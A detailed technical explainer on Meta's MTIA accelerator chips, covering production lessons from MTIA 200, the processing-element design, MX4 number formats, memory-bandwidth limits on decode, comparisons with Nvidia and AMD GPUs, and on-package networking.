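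Some of the gain came from merging small operations. The model had hundreds of normalisation layers, which rescale numbers between other steps, and the engineers grouped these so the chip spent less time starting them. They also combined several fully connected layers that shared an input, which left fewer intermediate results to store.

One proposed improvement tripled the amount of embedding data entering the main part of the model. The activations no longer fitted in SRAM, and throughput fell by 90%. The engineers rejected the change and instead added two more dense layers, which improved the predictions by a similar amount and whose activations still fitted. The original change might have been acceptable on a GPU with HBM, so the chip had started to influence the design of the model.

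The model pairs each user with many ads, and it used to copy the user's data for every ad at the start. Delaying the copies until the model needed them raised throughput by 17%. Finally, the engineers combined two kinds of embedding lookup into one job, so that lookups for a new request were less likely to delay the previous request. The time within which 99% of requests finished fell from 99 to 86 milliseconds, which left room for more traffic under the limit of 100 milliseconds.

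Simple models needed less optimisation because they fit into SRAM from the start. Maddury and colleagues reported that four to six months of optimisation more than doubled the performance of complex models. Meta has many models too small to justify months of an engineer's time, and Coburn and colleagues admitted that supporting them all was still a challenge.

### Problems in production

Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and servers normally use error-correcting code (ECC) to repair the damage. The cheap LPDDR memory on MTIA 200 has no built-in ECC. The chip's memory controller could provide it, but less efficiently, and Meta's designers had left open whether to use it. In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24% showed memory errors, usually on a single card.

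Meta considered tolerating the errors, since recommendations are statistical guesses anyway. Its engineers deliberately flipped bits and found that an error in some places, such as the row number for an embedding lookup, could ruin the output. The product teams could detect the consequences, such as a drop in advertising revenue, but there would have been too many incidents to investigate. Meta switched ECC on, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. The published results already include this loss.

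In 2024 a stress test revealed a fault in the chip's design. About 1% of the servers in the test lost contact with an MTIA chip under full load, as did about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The chip's control core was waiting for data from the host server's memory, but that data was stuck behind earlier transfers that were waiting for the control core. Meta fixed the deadlock by updating the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, to move the data into SRAM. It released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 200 across its data centres that year, whereas it could deploy only one or two a year for GPUs from other companies.

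Other results were better than expected. After tests on about 3,000 chips, Meta raised the clock speed from the planned 1.1 GHz to 1.35 GHz with hardly any additional failures, and throughput rose by 5–20%. Six months into production, it also cut the power budget of each rack by nearly 40%, because its early estimates, based on models not yet optimised for the chip, had been too high.

Several features were less useful than Meta had hoped. Computing with 8-bit integers (INT8) should double the speed of the dense layers, but converting numbers into and out of the format reduced the speedup to about 1.6 times for large layers, and often to a few percent for a whole model. Most of Meta's recommendation models stayed in 16-bit floating point. The chip could also skip some of the zeros in a model's weights, but few models had enough zeros in their largest layers to use this without losing accuracy.

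### From MTIA 200 to MTIA 300

In MTIA 300, Meta replaced MTIA 200's cheap LPDDR memory with 216 GB of HBM3E, a recent version of HBM, which raised bandwidth about 30-fold. Peak BF16 compute rose only 3.4-fold, so the ratio of compute to external bandwidth fell from about 860 operations per byte to about 100.

Training explains much of the change. Each layer's activations have to be kept until the backward pass, and batches are large, so SRAM is far too small. Training also has to update embedding rows, not just read them. Meta (2026) added that the larger memory allows bigger batches on each chip, which means fewer chips and less communication between them. Bland and colleagues described the design as favouring HBM and networking over arithmetic.

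MTIA 300 also has far more network bandwidth. Its built-in interfaces total 1.2 TB per second, whereas each MTIA 200 chip had about 4 GB per second of its server's Ethernet connection to itself.

MTIA 300 has a thermal design power of 800 watts, about nine times that of MTIA 200. Meta showed the next generation, MTIA 400, in a liquid-cooled system.

Meta has also switched from stating 8-bit speed in INT8 to stating it in the floating-point formats FP8 and MX8. Floating-point numbers cover a wider range of values than integers, which suits the gradients in training, and Meta's recommendation models had made little use of INT8.

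Meta says it kept the basic plan of the compute section and several parts of the processing elements. The table's manufacturing details for MTIA 300 come from ServeTheHome.

| Feature | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 | Kept or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute layout | 8 × 8 grid of processing elements | 12 × 6 grid of processing elements | Kept, slightly larger |
| Main software | PyTorch, Triton | PyTorch, Triton | Kept |
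| Main workload | Recommendation inference | Recommendation training | Changed |
| External memory | LPDDR5, 64–128 GB | HBM3E, 216 GB | Changed |
| External memory bandwidth | 0.2 TB/s | 6.1 TB/s | 30 times higher |
| 8-bit format in the specifications | INT8 | FP8/MX8 | Changed to floating point |
| Network bandwidth per chip | About 4 GB/s, through the server | 1.2 TB/s, built in | About 290 times higher |
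| Chips per host CPU | 12 | 1 | Changed |
| Thermal design power | 85–90 W | 800 W | About nine times higher |
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 3 nm for compute, 5 nm for input and output | Changed in part |

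## How the chips compute

An MTIA chip does nearly all of its arithmetic in a grid of identical processing elements. Each element has two small processor cores, its own memory, and several units that each do one kind of operation very quickly. Meta lists these parts in its March post and refers readers to a paper by Coburn and colleagues for how the parts work. The paper covers MTIA 200, whose elements have the same basic design as those of MTIA 300.

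### One matrix multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In a fully connected layer, for example, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and as many outputs, each output takes 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions. Suppose MTIA 200 runs this layer for a batch of 512 examples. The result is a table of 512 by 1,024 numbers, which software can divide among the chip's 64 elements so that each computes a block of 64 examples by 128 outputs.

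For this block, an element needs 64 rows of inputs and 128 columns of weights, each 1,024 numbers long. At two bytes per number, the inputs take up 128 KB and the weights 256 KB. Together they would fill the element's 384 KB of local memory and leave no room for results, so the software has to bring in the data in slices.

The fabric interface, a unit that copies data into and out of the element, fetches the first slice from the chip's shared SRAM or from external memory. If the numbers are in the wrong order for the multiplication, the memory layout unit can transpose or reshape them.

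The dot product engine then multiplies the matrices. It holds part of one matrix in place and streams the other past it from local memory, so it can use each number it holds many times before replacing it. The engine has two tiles, each with 32 rows of 32 bytes, or 16 numbers per row in a 16-bit format. In one clock cycle, a tile multiplies 16 incoming numbers by the matching numbers in all 32 rows and adds up the products for each row. Together, the tiles do 1,024 multiplications and 1,024 additions per cycle. At 1.35 GHz, this comes to 2.76 TFLOPS per element, which matches the figure Coburn and colleagues report, and 177 TFLOPS for the whole chip.

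Each output needs 1,024 products, not just sixteen, so the reduction engine keeps a running total for each output and adds the partial sums as they arrive. The inputs are 16-bit, but the sums are 32-bit to limit the rounding errors that build up over dozens of additions. Software can also split a long sum between elements. A dedicated network then carries the partial total to the neighbouring element without going through memory, and that element adds its own share.

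Finished totals go to a unit that handles everything other than matrix multiplication, called the SIMD engine in MTIA 200 and the special function unit in the newer chips. This unit applies the layer's activation function, a nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. MTIA 200 approximates more complicated activation functions with lookup tables. The unit can also convert the results to a shorter format. The fabric interface then copies the finished block out of the element. At peak speed, the multiplication takes about six microseconds.

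ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips talk that the special function unit in MTIA 400 can also gather 64 values in one cycle. A gather collects numbers from scattered addresses, a task the fabric interface handles badly because it copies data in bulk.

### The cores that issue the commands

The two cores in each element use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They run the program, while specialised units do the heavy arithmetic. A core issues a command such as "multiply these two blocks" and continues without waiting for the result. The command processor, a separate piece of hardware, starts each command once its data is ready.

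*Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how MTIA 200 coordinates reads and writes in local memory. The program divides the memory into circular buffers, which work like queues. One pointer marks how far a unit has written into the buffer, and another marks how far a unit has read. If the dot product engine tries to read past the write pointer, the hardware blocks it until the fabric interface has delivered enough data. The processing element can therefore safely fetch the second slice of a matrix while it is still multiplying the first.

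A GPU hides such delays by keeping many groups of threads in progress. When one group has to wait, a hardware scheduler switches to another. On MTIA, the overlap depends on the order in which the program issues its commands, so the compiler, or the engineer who writes the program by hand, has to do more to hide the delays.

Meta's first programs for MTIA 200 ran inefficiently, particularly on small matrices, because the cores could not issue commands fast enough to keep the other units busy. According to Coburn and colleagues, Meta had added more powerful commands to the chip to prevent this, including some that spare the cores from writing the same settings repeatedly, but the first programs did not use them. Both cores in an element can issue commands, so the compiler has to divide the work between them. In MTIA 200, only one of the two can run vector instructions, which process 64 bytes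 at once, and the compiler must allow for the extra time that core spends on them. In MTIA 300, both cores can run vector instructions, which should make the work easier to divide.

The vector instructions handle operations that the specialised units do not support. They cover more operations and number formats, but run more slowly. For example, MTIA 200's SIMD engine is twice as fast as the vector core in the 16-bit format FP16 and four times as fast in BF16, also a 16-bit format.

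A separate control core assigns jobs to the whole grid. On MTIA 200, it launches a job in less than a microsecond, after improvements that cut launch time by up to 80%. Without those improvements, launching the six-microsecond multiplication could have taken nearly as long as running it. On MTIA 300, according to Bland and colleagues, the control core also keeps jobs in order and checks that the elements are ready to receive them. It does the same for communication jobs, so a program can put compute and communication jobs in one queue.

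### Spare elements and extra chiplets

Chip factories cannot avoid tiny defects, and a single one can disable a processing element. Meta therefore puts redundant elements on its compute chiplets to improve the yield, the share of chiplets it can use. Each MTIA 400 compute chiplet has a working grid of eight by six elements and one additional row.

If each element had a hypothetical 1% chance of being faulty, all 48 would work on 62% of chiplets. With a spare row that could replace any one faulty row, about 90% of chiplets would be usable. If the wiring let each column bypass its own faulty element, the share would be about 98%. ServeTheHome's notes do not mention which method Meta uses. Spare elements cannot compensate for defects elsewhere, such as in the control core.

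MTIA 300 has all 72 of its processing elements on one compute chiplet. MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets in the middle of the package, each with 48 working elements. Memory stacks line their sides, and two network chiplets sit along the bottom edge of the package. A chiplet at the top edge, which Meta calls the SoC chiplet, connects the package to the host server. MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets arranged in a square, with the same kinds of chiplet around them.

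Meta divides the compute section into chiplets partly because the machines that print chips can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. MTIA 200, a single piece of silicon measuring 25.6 by 16.4 millimetres, already took up about half of that area. Smaller chiplets also waste less silicon when a defect ruins one.

Most of MTIA 400's extra speed over MTIA 300 comes from faster processing elements. Peak BF16 compute rose fivefold, while the number of elements rose by only a third, from 72 to 96. Each element's peak is therefore 3.75 times as high, at about 31 TFLOPS compared with 8.3. ServeTheHome reported that Meta had packed the multipliers more densely into the dot product engine, and a higher clock speed may also have contributed.

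Elements this fast also need data sooner. MTIA 400 carries the data over a mesh of connections with extensive congestion controls. MTIA 200 already had one such control, called a leaky bucket, which holds back bursts of traffic and releases them at a steady rate.

### How MX4 stores a number

A multiplier for short numbers takes up much less silicon than one for long numbers, so a chip can fit more of them. But four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In the Open Compute Project's standard for MX (microscaling) formats, the four-bit values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. If a layer's weights were all around 0.05, they would all round to 0. The standard therefore gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale, a power of two stored in eight bits. ServeTheHome uses the standard's name, MXFP4, for the format in MTIA 400. Meta says the chip supports "enhanced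 versions" of MX8 and MX4, so its formats may differ from the standard in some details.

Take a block of 32 weights in which the largest is 0.088. The encoder picks a scale that puts this weight near the top of the four-bit range. The largest power of two that fits into 0.088 is 1/16, and the largest among the four-bit values is 4, so the scale is 1/16 divided by 4, or 1/64. The encoder divides every weight by 1/64 and rounds the result to the nearest available value. Five of the 32 weights might come out like this:

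| Weight | Divided by 1/64 | Nearest four-bit value | Stored bits | Weight after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 5.63 | 6 | 0111 | 0.0938 |
| 0.052 | 3.33 | 3 | 0101 | 0.0469 |
| 0.031 | 1.98 | 2 | 0100 | 0.0313 |
| −0.020 | −1.28 | −1.5 | 1011 | −0.0234 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |

The scale, 1/64, is 2⁻⁶. The encoder stores the exponent plus a fixed offset of 127, so −6 becomes 121, or 01111001 in binary. The whole block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, an average of 4.25 bits per weight, compared with 8.25 in MX8 and 16 in BF16.

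An unusually large weight reduces the precision of the others in its block. If one of the other weights in this block were 0.8, the scale would have to rise to 1/8. The first two weights in the table would then both decode to 0.0625, and the other three would become zero. Because each block has only 32 weights, a large one affects at most 31 others. MTIA 200 used coarser scaling for INT8, with one scale for each row of a matrix. Its reduction engine found the smallest and largest values, and the chip derived the scales from them.

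The shared scale adds little work to a multiplication. The hardware can multiply 32 pairs of four-bit numbers, add up the products, and then apply the scales of the two blocks once. Both scales are powers of two, so the hardware only has to add their exponents to combine them.

MTIA 400 also has an 8-bit training format in which each 16-by-16 block of numbers shares a scale. The block is probably square because training uses each weight matrix both as stored and with its rows and columns swapped, for the backward pass. A square block can keep its scale after the swap, whereas a strip of 32 numbers along a row would then run down a column, and the chip would have to compute new scales.

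### Attention and custom formats in MTIA 450

Faster multipliers speed up the attention part of a language model less than other parts, because attention also includes a step called softmax. The model compares a token with each earlier one to get a score, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

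The dot product engine cannot calculate exponentials, which softmax requires, so slower units do this work. On MTIA 200, peak speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication is 32 times that of the SIMD engine. If softmax takes 20% of the time for attention, and a new chip does only the matrix multiplication four times as fast, attention runs 2.5 times as fast and softmax takes half of the new total time.

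FlashAttention, a popular way of computing attention, adds some work of this kind. It handles the earlier tokens in blocks, so the chip never writes out the full table of scores, which saves a lot of memory traffic. But the chip has to keep a running maximum and a running sum for softmax, and correct its earlier results whenever the maximum changes.

Meta says that new hardware in MTIA 450 relieves the bottlenecks in softmax and FlashAttention and makes feed-forward layers more efficient. Meta did not explain in its March post what the hardware does. One guess that fits the description is a faster circuit for exponentials.

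Meta says its custom number formats preserve the quality of a model's output and increase FLOPS while taking up hardly any extra chip area. The post doesn't give their layout or any accuracy tests, so outsiders cannot check the claim about quality. MTIA 500 is due to have more formats and more hardware of this kind.

MTIA 450 can mix low-precision formats in one calculation without software converting the numbers first. It might, for instance, multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations. Skipping the conversion avoids a problem with MTIA 200, where such conversions used up much of the expected gain from INT8.

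### Where the factor of 25 comes from

Meta's figure of a 25-fold increase in compute compares MTIA 500's speed in the 4-bit MX4 format with MTIA 300's in the 8-bit MX8 format. Meta states both formats in its post, but The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* repeated the figure without them. When both chips use the same precision, the increase is 8.3-fold, both at 8 bits and in BF16. The rest of the increase comes from the change of format, since MTIA 500 is three times as fast in MX4 as in MX8.

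| Step | BF16 and FP8/MX8 | MX4 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 to 400 | 5 times | No MX4 figure for MTIA 300 |
| MTIA 400 to 450 | 1.17 times | 1.75 times |
| MTIA 450 to 500 | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Whole series | 8.3 times | 2.5 times, from MTIA 400 |

Most of the gain in the older formats therefore came with MTIA 400. MTIA 450 adds little except in MX4.

Meta's way of counting makes sense for a model that works well in MX4, because its owner will want to know how fast each chip can run it, and MTIA 300 has no mode faster than 8-bit. But few models are likely to move from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 and change format on the way, because MTIA 300 mainly trains recommendation models and Meta designed MTIA 500 for generative inference.

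Even a language model that did so would rarely become 25 times as fast. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed, and it rises only 4.5-fold across the series. Switching from 8.25 to 4.25 bits per number nearly halves the data the chip has to read. Together, the two gains would make decode about 8.8 times as fast at best, if the weights and the KV cache are both in MX4. Prefill depends more on arithmetic, so its speedup could come closer to 25-fold.

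A chip's peak figure can be a poor guide to its performance. MTIA 300 has by far the lowest peak of the four chips, yet Meta's presenters at Hot Chips said it matched GPUs in training recommendation models. They also showed a speedup of more than 1.8 times in the forward and backward passes, which they credited to memory and cache bandwidth and to purpose-built units. ServeTheHome's notes do not identify the GPU or explain why the chip only matched GPUs overall despite this speedup.

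### Compute per watt

The chips' power limits rise with their speed, from 800 watts per module for MTIA 300 to 1,700 for MTIA 500. The values below are each chip's peak compute divided by its thermal design power, with the 85-watt MTIA 200 included for comparison.

| Peak TFLOPS per watt | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
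| 8-bit (INT8 on MTIA 200, FP8/MX8 on the others) | 4.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| MX4 | – | – | 10 | 15 | 17.6 |

MTIA 300 delivers much less compute per watt than MTIA 200. Its power budget also has to cover HBM and twelve network interfaces. Using it as the baseline therefore makes the later chips' gains look larger. At 8 bits, compute per watt rises 3.9-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, but only 1.4-fold from MTIA 200. The claimed 25-fold increase in compute is about 12-fold per watt, and that figure still includes the change of number format.

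From MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, peak compute in BF16 and MX8 rises by a sixth, and so does the power limit, so peak compute per watt in those formats stays the same. In MX4, it rises by 50%. MTIA 450 also has to power memory with twice the bandwidth, so its arithmetic units may have become more efficient in BF16 and MX8 without raising the whole chip's compute per watt.

The ratios describe limits that a chip seldom reaches. MTIA 200 typically draws 65 watts, below its limit of 85, according to Coburn and colleagues.

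## How much memory the chips have, and how fast it is

Meta considers HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference because, during decode, a chip cannot generate tokens faster than its memory delivers the model's weights.

### The speed limit for one user

For a single conversation, the limit is a simple division:

tokens per second ≤ HBM bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, at four bits per parameter, the chip must read 20 GB from memory for every token it writes. MTIA 400 can read 9.2 TB per second, so each token takes at least 2.2 milliseconds and an answer cannot come faster than 460 tokens per second. The limit is 920 tokens per second for MTIA 450, which can read 18.4 TB/s, and 1,380 for MTIA 500, which can read 27.6 TB/s.

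One token requires about 80 billion operations, which MTIA 400 can do in less than seven microseconds at its peak MX4 speed. Its multipliers would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not make the chip faster for this user.

Actual speeds are lower than these limits. With the shared scales of the MX4 format, each parameter takes up 4.25 bits, which lowers MTIA 400's limit from 460 to about 430 tokens per second. The chip also has to read the KV cache, the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. Suppose the model has 60 layers and, for each token, stores a key and a value in every layer, each made up of 1,024 one-byte numbers. Each token then adds about 0.12 MB to the cache, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 12 GB. Reading that along with 20 GB of weights cuts MTIA 450's limit from 920 to about 570 tokens per second.

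Operators can raise the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens on average, the chip reads a third as many bytes of weights per token. Operators can also split the weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only its own share. Eight MTIA 450 chips could read the 20 GB in about 0.14 milliseconds, but they would also need time to exchange results in every layer.

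### Sharing each read among many users

Meta would rarely use a whole chip for one person. The chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, so the reading time stays the same as the batch grows, while the amount of arithmetic rises with every user. At some batch size the reading and the arithmetic take equally long, and beyond that size the arithmetic limits the speed.

For 4-bit weights, this batch size is the chip's peak MX4 compute divided by four times its memory bandwidth, regardless of the model's size. The four is the two operations each weight needs per user, divided by the half byte each weight occupies.

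| 40 billion active parameters in 4 bits, ignoring scales and cache | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 460 | 920 | 1,380 |
| Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 326 | 285 | 272 |
| Most tokens per second for the whole batch | 150,000 | 262,500 | 375,000 |

Up to that threshold, serving more users takes almost no extra time. In theory, MTIA 450 could serve 285 people at 920 tokens per second each. In 8-bit and 16-bit formats, the threshold is the same for MTIA 400 but about a third lower for MTIA 450 and 500.

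For many current models, a busy data centre would not reach the arithmetic limit as easily as these thresholds suggest, partly because mixture-of-experts layers split the batch so that each expert handles only a small share of the tokens. With 8 of 128 experts working on each token, MTIA 450 would need about 4,600 users, rather than 285, before arithmetic became the limit in those layers.

The KV cache has an even larger effect because users can't share it. In the 60-layer example, MTIA 450 takes as long to read a 570-token cache as to do one user's arithmetic for the weights. If the average conversation is longer than that, roughly a page of text, arithmetic can't become the limit at any batch size. This threshold is about 500 tokens on MTIA 400 and 600 on MTIA 500.

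With 285 users whose conversations average 4,000 tokens, the caches total 140 GB, seven times the size of the weights. One step takes MTIA 450 at least 8.7 milliseconds, so each user gets at most about 115 tokens per second instead of 920. The arithmetic for the weights would take only an eighth of that time.

So Meta's emphasis on bandwidth is justified for decode even with large batches, though this depends on the model. Some models compress the keys and values heavily, and with a cache a tenth as large, arithmetic rather than bandwidth could still limit decode speed in conversations of several thousand tokens.

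### What fits into memory

Memory capacity determines which models a chip can hold and how many conversations it can keep open. With the example's 20 GB of weights loaded, the 288 GB MTIA 450 has room for the caches of about 21 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The largest MTIA 500, with 512 GB, would have room for 40.

This example can understate the memory needed, though, because it assumes that the 40 billion parameters are the whole model. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may be only the active part of a trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each take up 531 GB, slightly more than the largest MTIA 500 can hold. Two MTIA 450 chips could store them with about 45 GB left for caches. A full scale-up group of 72 chips has 20.7 TB of memory with MTIA 400 or MTIA 450, and up to 36.9 TB with MTIA 500.

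Meta doubled the bandwidth of MTIA 450 but left its capacity unchanged. One way to see the benefit is to work out how long each chip needs to read its entire memory once:

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| Time to read all of it (milliseconds) | 35 | 31 | 16 | 14–19 |
| Full reads per second | 28 | 32 | 64 | 54–72 |

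A chip whose memory is full of weights and active caches has to read nearly all of it at every step. A full MTIA 400 can therefore give each user only about 32 tokens per second, and a full MTIA 450 about 64. If Meta had doubled the capacity instead of the bandwidth, the chip could have held more conversations, but each would have run at half of MTIA 400's speed when the memory was full.

### 9.2 or 9.4 terabytes per second

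Meta's table from March lists the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 as 9.2 TB/s, but ServeTheHome reported 9.4 TB/s from Meta's slides at the Hot Chips conference in August. The higher figure is unlikely to be a reporter's typing error, because the slides also gave a 46-fold increase over MTIA 200. Meta (2024) gave the older chip's bandwidth as 204.8 GB/s, and 9.4 TB/s is about 46 times that, while 9.2 TB/s is about 45 times.

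The difference may come from the speed of the memory chips. MTIA 400 has eight stacks of HBM3E, each with 1,024 data lines. Each line has to carry 9.0 gigabits per second to reach a total of 9.2 TB/s, or 9.2 gigabits per second to reach 9.4 TB/s. Meta may have found in testing that it could run the memory slightly faster than planned. In the example above, the change would raise the limit for one user from 460 to 470 tokens per second.

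### On-chip memory and embedding caches

MTIA 200's SRAM had 13 times the bandwidth of its external memory. According to ServeTheHome, MTIA 400's SRAM has five times the bandwidth of MTIA 200's, which comes to about 13.5 TB/s. That is less than 1.5 times the bandwidth of MTIA 400's HBM.

On-chip memory is still useful for data that the chip needs again immediately, such as the output of one layer that the next layer reads, and reading it takes less energy than reading HBM. But a program no longer slows down 13-fold when its data isn't in on-chip memory. MTIA 450's HBM will be faster than MTIA 400's on-chip SRAM, so Meta has presumably had to speed up the on-chip memory as well.

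On MTIA 300, software can divide the cache on the compute chiplet into separate areas. The chip attaches a few extra bits to each memory request to mark what the data is for. Bland and colleagues use this to keep their communication software's temporary buffers in one area. Otherwise, every large exchange between chips could push the model's data out of the cache, and the processing elements would have to fetch it from HBM again.

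MTIA 400 has two caches for embedding tables, but ServeTheHome names only one, the host embedding cache. The name suggests that the complete tables stay in the host server's memory, while the chip's HBM holds copies of the frequently used rows.

Such a cache works well only if it rarely misses. If a batch needs 10 GB of embedding rows, HBM can deliver them in just over a millisecond. The chip connects to the host over PCIe Gen6, which carries roughly 128 GB/s in each direction with the usual 16 lanes. If only 1% of the rows were missing from the cache, fetching them from the host would take about 0.8 milliseconds, nearly as long as reading the other 99% from HBM. On MTIA 200, a cache in SRAM served about half of the lookups. HBM holds about a thousand times as much data, so a cache there should serve far more, but ServeTheHome's report doesn't include Meta's hit rate for MTIA 400.

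### Compared with Nvidia's and AMD's chips

In March, Meta wrote that MTIA 450's memory bandwidth was "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". Tom's Hardware took this to mean Nvidia's H100 and H200, which were no longer Nvidia's fastest chips. The claim also holds for Nvidia's faster B200 and AMD's MI350 series. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 8 TB/s for the B200, and AMD gives the same figure for the MI350 series. MTIA 450 is due to have 2.3 times as much.

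This is a big change from MTIA 200. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025) compared the memory of nine accelerators, and MTIA 200 had by far the lowest bandwidth, about a fortieth of the B200's.

| Chip | HBM capacity (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | MTIA 450's bandwidth in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On sale in March 2026** | | | |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 5.5 times |
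| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 3.8 times |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| AMD MI350 series | 288 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| **Newer GPUs** | | | |
| Nvidia Rubin (in NVL72 racks) | 288 | 19.2 | 4% lower |
| AMD MI455X | 432 | 23.3 | 21% lower |
| **Meta** | | | |
| MTIA 400 | 288 | 9.2 | 2 times |
| MTIA 450 | 288 | 18.4 | – |
| MTIA 500 | 384–512 | 27.6 | 33% lower |

Meta compared MTIA 450, which is due in 2027, only with "existing" chips, meaning those that customers could buy in early 2026. Nvidia had presented its next GPU, Rubin, in January 2026 with a planned bandwidth of 22 TB/s, more than MTIA 450's, but ServeTheHome noted at the time that Rubin was not shipping yet.

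That comparison will be out of date by the time MTIA 450 arrives. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported that Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said on December 1 that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

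But Rubin's lead over MTIA 450 has shrunk. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported in October that Nvidia had quietly lowered the specifications. The bandwidth of a Rubin GPU in the 72-GPU rack fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, while the rack's memory capacity stayed the same, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Nvidia made a larger cut to the total bandwidth of the eight-GPU system, from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU. MTIA 450 would therefore be faster than this version of Rubin and slightly slower than the one in the 72-GPU rack.

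AMD's MI455X has a clearer advantage, with 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 50% more memory than MTIA 450, according to AMD. In July, Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* still described it as an upcoming product, so MTIA 450 may not reach data centres much later than the MI455X.

The newer GPUs also have much more compute. Nvidia gives Rubin 35 PFLOPS of dense 4-bit compute for training, while MTIA 450 will have 21. (Nvidia's higher figure of 50 PFLOPS for inference assumes that the chip can skip some zeros in the model.) StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* gives up to 40 PFLOPS for AMD's chip. MTIA 450 would have 96% of Rubin's bandwidth but 60% of its dense 4-bit compute. By the calculation used above for Meta's chips, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 460 on Rubin and 430 on the MI455X, compared with 285 on MTIA 450. This fits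 Meta's argument that makers of mainstream GPUs build in more arithmetic than decode needs. The older B200 fits the argument less well, since its threshold is about 280, almost the same as MTIA 450's.

Meta's bandwidth target for MTIA 450 looks achievable. HBM4 memory has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. Eight HBM4 stacks would reach 18.4 TB/s with each line running at 9.0 gigabits per second, the same speed that the March figure implies for MTIA 400. Nvidia's Rubin, which also has eight stacks, already runs each line at about 9.4 gigabits per second, although Nvidia had aimed for 10.7. AMD's MI455X runs each line at only about 7.6 but reaches a higher total because it has twelve stacks, as Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* explains.

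MTIA 500's planned bandwidth will be harder to reach. Eight stacks of 48 or 64 GB would provide its capacities of 384 and 512 GB, but each data line would then have to carry about 13.5 gigabits per second, well above what Nvidia now gets from HBM4. Meta would need either a faster generation of memory or more stacks. If it reaches the planned bandwidth, MTIA 500 will have 44% more than Rubin and 18% more than the MI455X.

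Another rival is likely by late 2027, since Nvidia is working on a successor called Rubin Ultra. A shortage of HBM has made Rubin Ultra's specifications uncertain. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory than planned. One had only 192 GB, and some went back to ordinary HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The shortage could leave MTIA 500 with larger and faster memory than Rubin Ultra, if Meta can secure enough HBM for its own chip.

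## How the chips communicate

MTIA 300 is the first Meta chip with network connections inside the package. It also has separate hardware that exchanges data during recommendation training while the processing elements keep computing.

### How a transfer starts

Each of the two network chiplets holds six of the chip's twelve network interfaces, which run over Ethernet at 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s). The interfaces use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets them read from one chip's memory and write to another's without involving either host processor.

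In an ordinary GPU server, the network interface is a separate card that receives data over PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a computer. MTIA 300 exchanges data with other chips without using PCIe, which would be far too slow. Even the PCIe Gen6 connection on the newer MTIA 400 carries only about 128 GB/s, and MTIA 300's twelve network interfaces at full speed would fill more than nine such connections.

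Each transfer begins with a short instruction that gives the location, length and destination of the data. Normally, software puts the instruction into a queue in memory and then writes to a special address, the doorbell, to alert the network interface. The interface must then read the instruction from the queue before fetching any data. On MTIA 300, software writes the instruction directly to the doorbell address, so a single write delivers it and starts the transfer. Krishnamurthy and Bland say this "express doorbell" saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation. An interface can send 80 KB in that time, so the saving matters for small messages but very little for a 100 MB transfer, which takes a millisecond.

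The drawback is that each interface must hold all its waiting instructions in its own small memory, which limits how many instructions and open connections it can handle. Meta could have let the interfaces move rarely used connections to HBM, but that would have taken more chip area. Bland and colleagues say Meta's workloads stay well within the limits.

### The message engines

Sixteen message engines, in two groups of eight, control the twelve network interfaces, and any engine can use any interface. The engines sit at the edges of the chip, next to the cache and HBM. Each has a small RISC-V core that works through a list of instructions, a block that passes each transfer to the right network interface, and a unit that adds or copies data.

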